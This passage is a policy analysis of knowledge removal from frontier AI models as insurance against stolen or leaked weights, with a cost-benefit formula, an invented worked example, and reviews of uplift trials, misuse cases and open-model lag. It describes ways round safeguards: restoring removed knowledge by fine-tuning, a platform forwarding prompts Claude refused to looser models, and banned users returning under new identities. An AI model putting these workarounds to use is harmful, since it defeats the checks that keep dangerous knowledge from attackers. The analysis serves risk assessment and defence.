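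A thief could also try to restore the missing skills by having the model practice. A computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, so a stolen model could attempt thousands of attacks on old, flawed software and learn from the ones that succeed. The thief wouldn't need to collect expert answers. This method isn't available in biology, because checking whether a procedure works usually takes laboratory time and materials.

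Anthropic relies on safeguards to limit what customers can do with Opus 5's hacking ability. The safeguards let anyone use the model to look for flaws in source code, the form in which people write programs, but block the same search in compiled programs, a technique Anthropic says is more commonly used for attacks. A thief running the model would not face this block.

Removal might work slightly better against attacks on specialised equipment, such as power station controllers. Few documents describe these machines and few customers ask about them, so the details resemble the rare biological facts that filters handle best. A filtered model would know less about a particular controller, but a thief who had the manual could put it in the prompt.

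## How much the insurance is worth

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model has drawbacks for the developer whether or not anyone steals the weights. As insurance, it helps only if someone does steal them, and only as much as the missing knowledge hinders the thief. A foreign intelligence service is much more likely than an amateur to obtain the weights, but missing virology knowledge would hinder the service much less.

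### A formula and an invented example

To estimate the benefit, multiply five quantities for each kind of holder and add up the results:

$$\text{harm averted per year}=\sum_{\text{holders}} p \times a \times u \times r \times L$$

- *p* is the chance that this kind of holder obtains the weights in a given year.
- *a* is the chance that a holder with the weights attempts an attack.
- *u* is how much the model's dangerous knowledge adds to the attempt's chance of success, compared with the holder's other sources of help.
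- *r* is the share of *u* that removal withholds, after allowing for whatever the holder can teach back or look up.
- *L* is the loss from a successful attack.

Removal is worthwhile as insurance if the sum exceeds the yearly cost of removal to the developer and its customers. Every number in this example is invented. The last column gives the harm averted in millionths of *L*.

| Holder | *p* | *a* | *u* | *r* | Harm averted |
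|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Criminals | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Public leak | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 7.00 |
| Total | | | | | 8.05 |

The total is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ times *L*, so removal would be worth about $8 million a year if a successful attack cost $1 trillion. The public leak accounts for 87% of that and theft by a state for less than 1%, even though state theft is five times more likely.

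Now suppose one person downloads the leaked model, teaches it the missing knowledge and posts the result. Everyone else can use the restored version, so *r* for the leak falls from 0.7 to, say, 0.1. The leak contributes 1 instead of 7, and the total drops by three quarters, to 2.05.

The total also depends on when the restored version appears. If the leaked model stays ahead of other downloadable models for six months and the restored version appears after three months, *r* for the leak averages 0.4 over the six months and the total is 5.05.

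If a filtered model leaked, a version with its knowledge of dangerous viruses restored would probably take longer to appear than one without refusals. This is untested, because no filtered frontier model has leaked. Open-weight models without refusals are common because many people want them, often for harmless reasons, and can make them without specialist text. Fewer people want to restore knowledge of dangerous viruses, and they need suitable papers to do it. The person most likely to try may be a biologist who wants a better research assistant and shares the restored model in good faith.

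The example also simplifies in ways that could change the result. It uses the same *L* for every holder, but a state could probably do far more damage than an amateur. If a state's attack caused a hundred times the loss, state theft would contribute 5 instead of 0.05, or 38% of a new total of 13. The example also leaves out the chance that one kind of escape leads to another. If one state theft in ten ended with the weights on a public website, the chance of a leak would rise from 0.01 to 0.015, and the original total would rise by more than 40%.

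The formula also assumes that removal doesn't affect whether anyone attempts an attack. Some people might try only because they have a model that seems able to guide them. If removal deterred them, the formula would understate its benefit.

### The likeliest thieves need the knowledge least

A determined state is the most likely thief, but it needs the knowledge least because it has its own scientists. Amateurs would gain the most from a model that explains what experts know, but they have almost no chance of breaking into a frontier developer.

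Removal therefore provides most of its benefit in a public leak, the only route that puts the weights in amateurs' hands. But the evidence for this route is also the weakest, since no known leak has come from a developer's own servers. If the yearly chance of a leak were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the total in the example would fall from 8.05 to 1.75, and criminals would account for most of what remained.

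The chance of an attempted attack is harder still to estimate. After a leak, *a* is the chance that at least one of a very large number of people tries. If a million people downloaded the model and each had a one in 20 million chance of attempting an attack with it, *a* would be about 5%, the figure in the example. No survey could measure a rate as low as one in 20 million. Criminals who want money have little reason to release a pathogen, but they might sell the weights to someone who does.

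Developers can see better than anyone else what people ask their models for, but even they can't reliably tell what those people intend. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the people in the five cases were working scientists, and that Anthropic said it could not assert that they intended harm.

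*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports one case involving a grant application to study how to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. These cases are a reason not to set *a* at zero for people with state connections. But they are poor evidence of how much removal would hinder such people, who already knew enough virology to write a grant application.

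### What a model added in the laboratory

The best public evidence on *u* is a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one scientists commonly use in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

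The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work without help from other people. The models ran without safety classifiers, as they would on a thief's machines.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the comparison is very imprecise. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

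Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't rule out a difference large enough to greatly change the formula's result.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with AI models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The group with AI models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that access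 to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

The formula uses the added chance of success, but the pooled analysis gives a ratio, which is 1.32 for the three core tasks. Applied to the 6.6% success rate without models, that ratio adds about two percentage points, the same as the invented *u* for criminals and leaks. The range runs from a decrease of two points to an increase of nine.

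A real attack would need much more than these tasks, which began with a stocked laboratory and left out acquiring the materials. Each additional stage lowers the chance of overall success. If an attack has three independent stages and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each, the overall chance is 0.1%. A model that multiplied the chance at every stage by 1.42 would nearly triple the overall chance, to 0.29%, but *u* would be only 0.0019, a tenth of the figure in the example.

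The trial also compared people who had models with people who had none, so it measured the effect of a whole model, whereas removal takes away only part of one. The models' clearest benefit was in cell culture, a routine technique that any filter aimed at weapons would try to leave in place. They often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, where specialist knowledge might have helped more. Much of the help that the trial detected would therefore probably have survived filtering, so the result overestimates what dangerous knowledge contributed at the time.

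The study may underestimate how much newer models help. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and received GPT-5 only in the later weeks. People may also have become better at using models since then. Two fifths of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, especially for models with added tools or easier interfaces.

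### What the developers say about biological risk

Developers' judgements of their own models sound more alarming than the trial's results. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make such weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI classed its ChatGPT Agent as high in biological and chemical capability, and Google thought a successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach Google's critical capability level within months, as O'Brien and colleagues note.

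Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, so the two kinds of evidence concern the same system. They are compatible, because Anthropic said it couldn't rule out a substantial effect, and the trial's results didn't rule one out either. A company can sensibly decide whether to add safeguards on that basis, but *u* should be a best estimate, and a precautionary judgement is usually higher than a best estimate.

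By 2026 Anthropic was making the same precautionary assumption about Mythos 5.1, a far more capable model. Anthropic said the five misuse cases "provide evidence of capability" but could not show that anyone would use it to make a weapon, according to CBS News. In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan studies, analyse data and interpret experiments. Anthropic's classifiers had blocked the researcher from using its more capable models, so the researcher used a weaker one, Singh reports.

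The misuse cases suggest that trained scientists get more from current models than the novices in the trial did. Hong and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because an expert can spot a wrong answer and knows what to ask next. If so, the model as a whole could help a state more than an amateur. But *u* in the formula covers only the dangerous knowledge, which a state's scientists can get from journals. The help they can't get from journals, such as rapid analysis of their own results, comes mostly from general abilities that removal leaves in place.

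Without a laboratory comparison of filtered and unfiltered models, the product of *u* and *r* is less certain than either factor.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Stolen weights add little to what a person can do once an equally capable open-weight model is available. The most recent estimates put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, a shorter gap than the six to twelve months that O'Brien and colleagues cited in 2025.

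Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer figures that suggest a longer lag on some tasks. An October 2026 analysis puts it at six to seven months for hacking, and a September test puts it at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly.

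Government testers have reached similar estimates. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks and one released just under seven months earlier on a long simulated attack. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's CAISI found the model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

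| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The estimates use different tests and models, so the table doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and a shorter one in 2026. But it warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

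None of these figures covers dangerous biology, and AISI says its hacking results can't be used to draw conclusions about other abilities. On the GPQA science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9% in CAISI's tests. The gap was wider on FrontierScience, a set of harder problems, where they scored 74.5% and 83.0%. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though that test didn't check whether the answers were correct. These results suggest that an open model already offers much of what a thief would want, but they don't show how much of the specialist knowledge it has.

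Suppose an attacker needs a year for planning and laboratory work. A stolen model with a four-month lead is better than anything the attacker could download for only a third of that year, and one with a seven-month lead for 58% of it. Unless the estimate of *u* already accounts for this, the harm averted in the example should be two fifths to two thirds lower. The correction is smaller if the thief takes a model before its release, because the published lags are measured from one release to another. A model stolen three months before release would have three more months of lead.

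A short lag also makes imperfect removal more useful. After a leak, the removed knowledge only has to stay missing until an open-weight model with the same knowledge and ability appears. If that takes four months and nobody shares a version with the knowledge restored before then, removal has provided all the protection it could.

This assumes that open-weight developers leave the knowledge in. If they filtered it out too, the open models a thief could use instead would still lack it after they had caught up in general ability, and removing it from closed models would stay useful for longer. A ban on open-weight models would have a similar effect. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to impose one.

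People already switch models when one refuses. According to Singh, the researchers in the chikungunya case reached Claude through another company's platform, which automatically passed any prompt Claude rejected to models with looser safeguards. If a developer removed the knowledge from its own model, such users would turn to the same alternatives.

### What removal costs

The computing needed for filtering costs little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it can take to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in about a day and a half on 80 processors, or 2,880 chip-hours. That is 18% of the chip-hours they spent training one small model. The share of computation they report is much lower, at 0.83%, probably because the chips were idle during parts of the process. At the same rate per token, filtering 30 trillion tokens would take about 157,000 chip-hours and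 cost between $470,000 and $1.3 million, at $3 to $8.40 per chip-hour.

The larger drawback is that the model can't share the knowledge with people who would use it well. Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals can help scientists recognise a dangerous strain before it spreads, but it could also help someone create one. Anthropic made the same point about vaccines and cures, which can require the same information as a weapon. A model without that knowledge would be less useful to researchers who prepare for pandemics. If they became less effective as a result, *L* would rise.

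How much a developer loses by removing dangerous knowledge depends on what it already blocks. CBS News reports that Claude Fable 5 restricts access to "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries", so its ordinary users already go without much of this help. They would lose less from the removal than customers of a company that answered such questions freely. Most of the additional loss would fall on vetted biologists, who now use the more permissive version of the same weights.

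Filtering would still make the model somewhat worse for everyone, because it changes what the model can draw on in every exchange, while a classifier blocks only particular ones. A doctor's question about an unusual infection might pass the classifier but get a worse answer from the filtered model. Developers can't yet predict whether filtering one subject will damage the model's knowledge of another, which Casper and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

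Narrower filters would reduce the loss, but they might also reduce the protection. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can leave a durable gap in a model's knowledge, but filtering out a niche topic does not. They also cite an ineffective attempt to filter OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer might therefore have to remove more of a model's useful biology knowledge to get a higher *r*. O'Brien and colleagues are more hopeful, and regard making filters more accurate as an engineering problem that developers can solve.

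Even a small commercial loss could outweigh the benefit in the example. A company with $20 billion in yearly sales would lose $10 million if filtering reduced them by 0.05%. For the insurance to be worth $10 million a year, *L* would have to be about $1.2 trillion, or $4.9 trillion if somebody restored and reposted the leaked model. A severe pandemic could do damage on that scale, but most attacks would not. The case for paying a high price therefore depends heavily on the worst outcomes, whose probability is hardest to estimate.

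### Removal or better security

Better security reduces *p*, and removal reduces the harm an escape would cause. In the example, the expected harm from the dangerous knowledge is 12.5 millionths of *L* a year if the developer does neither. The table shows the share of that harm each choice would avert, assuming the security programme halves every holder's chance of getting the weights.

| Choice | Nobody restores a leaked model | Somebody restores and reposts it |
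|---|---|---|
| Removal alone | 64% | 16% |
| Security alone | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 82% | 58% |

Removal prevents more harm than security if the knowledge stays missing after a leak, and much less if it doesn't. Doing both prevents more harm than either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects, because each measure leaves less harm for the other to prevent. For example, once security has halved every *p*, removal prevents half as much harm as before.

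The best argument for funding removal before security is that security can't stop every attacker. Anthropic admits that no frontier developer can withstand the most capable states or sophisticated insiders, and a company can't raise its defences to that level in a year. It can filter the next model's training data for perhaps a million dollars, which also helps against jailbreaks. Nobody seems to have argued in print for funding removal first. Li and colleagues come closest, by recommending unlearning to providers of closed models.

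The formula shows a weakness in this argument. The attackers whom security can't stop are mainly states, which removal hinders least. Insiders support the argument better, because one insider with a grievance could put the weights online, where people whom removal would hinder could get them.

Supporters of putting security first can point out that it protects everything in the model. A stolen frontier model could help with hacking, surveillance and military planning, and removal does little about any of these. Security also protects the developer's investment, so the company has a commercial reason to pay for it. RAND's 2024 report is the most detailed account of what a security programme involves. Anthropic's current practice is close to this position, since it relies mainly on controls around the weights to keep Mythos 5.1's virology knowledge from the wrong people.

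But the most expensive security would do little to reduce this danger. In the example, halving the chance of theft by a state averts only 2% of the expected harm from dangerous knowledge, while halving the chance of a leak averts 40%. A developer worried mainly about amateurs using the model as a biology tutor should therefore begin with controls that stop one person from publishing the weights, such as requiring two people to approve access. The case for isolated data centres that could resist a foreign intelligence service rests on the other uses of a stolen model.

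The case for using both security and knowledge removal is that they fail under different conditions. An intruder who gets past the security still has to deal with the gap in the model's knowledge, and security can keep out intruders who could easily fill that gap. O'Brien and colleagues argue for combining defences, and AISI writes that several strategies could reduce risk, "especially in combination". Both are discussing open-weight models, where security against theft has no role, but the reasoning also applies to closed models.

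Developers are unlikely to have to choose between filtering and security because of money, since a million dollars spent on filtering would otherwise pay for only a handful of security engineers. The bigger tradeoff is with the product. Removing knowledge can make a model less useful to customers, while guarding the weights better only delays some of the developer's research. Security is therefore the natural first step for a developer that has neglected it. Once a developer has taken the cheap precautions, a narrow filter may well prevent more harm from amateurs than further security spending would.

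### A separate database for trusted users

A developer could reduce the cost to biologists by keeping the dangerous knowledge outside the model. It would train one filtered model for everybody and store the dual-use papers in a separate database. When a vetted virologist asked a question, the service would work like this:

1. The service checks the virologist's account and the purposes for which it has approval.
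2. A search program looks in the database for passages that bear on the question.
3. The service adds those passages to the prompt.
4. The filtered model reads them and answers.

For anyone else, the service would skip the database, and the model would answer from its training alone. The developer could remove a document or close an account at any time.

The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this would work for simple facts, but it might work less well for a virologist who wants judgement too. Circuit breaking interferes with reading hazardous passages, so the developer would also have to do without it or apply it only to the public version.

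The database would itself be a target for theft. If it were as large as the collection of papers used in O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack, a thief could copy it in 48 seconds at 100 megabits a second, while copying 5.6 terabytes of weights would take five days. Limiting outgoing traffic, one of the better defences for weights, would therefore do little to protect the database.

A stolen database of published papers might do limited harm on its own, though it would save an amateur the work of finding out which papers matter. It would be much more useful to someone who also had the weights and could have the model search it or fine-tune the model on it. If half of the criminals who stole the weights also got the database, and removal did nothing to stop them, the average *r* for criminals in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

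Trusted users could use a second, unfiltered model instead of a filtered model and a database of the removed knowledge. The unfiltered model would be worse to lose, because a single theft would yield both the model and the knowledge. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance of copying the weights of either model, and a 50% chance of reaching the database if they do. They would get both 5% of the time with the unfiltered model, and 2.5% of the time with the filtered model and database. Keeping the database on separate machines would lower the 2.5% further.

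A customer could also steal the collection by querying the service. If each question retrieved 20 papers and no paper came up twice, collecting all 24,453 would take only about 1,200 questions. The service could limit how many papers an account retrieves and show only the model's answers, but it would still need to know who its customers are. Singh reports that in the chikungunya case, the platform's operator regained access to Claude under new identities after Anthropic banned its accounts. A state that could pass off military researchers as civilians might find it easier to apply for access to the database than to break in.
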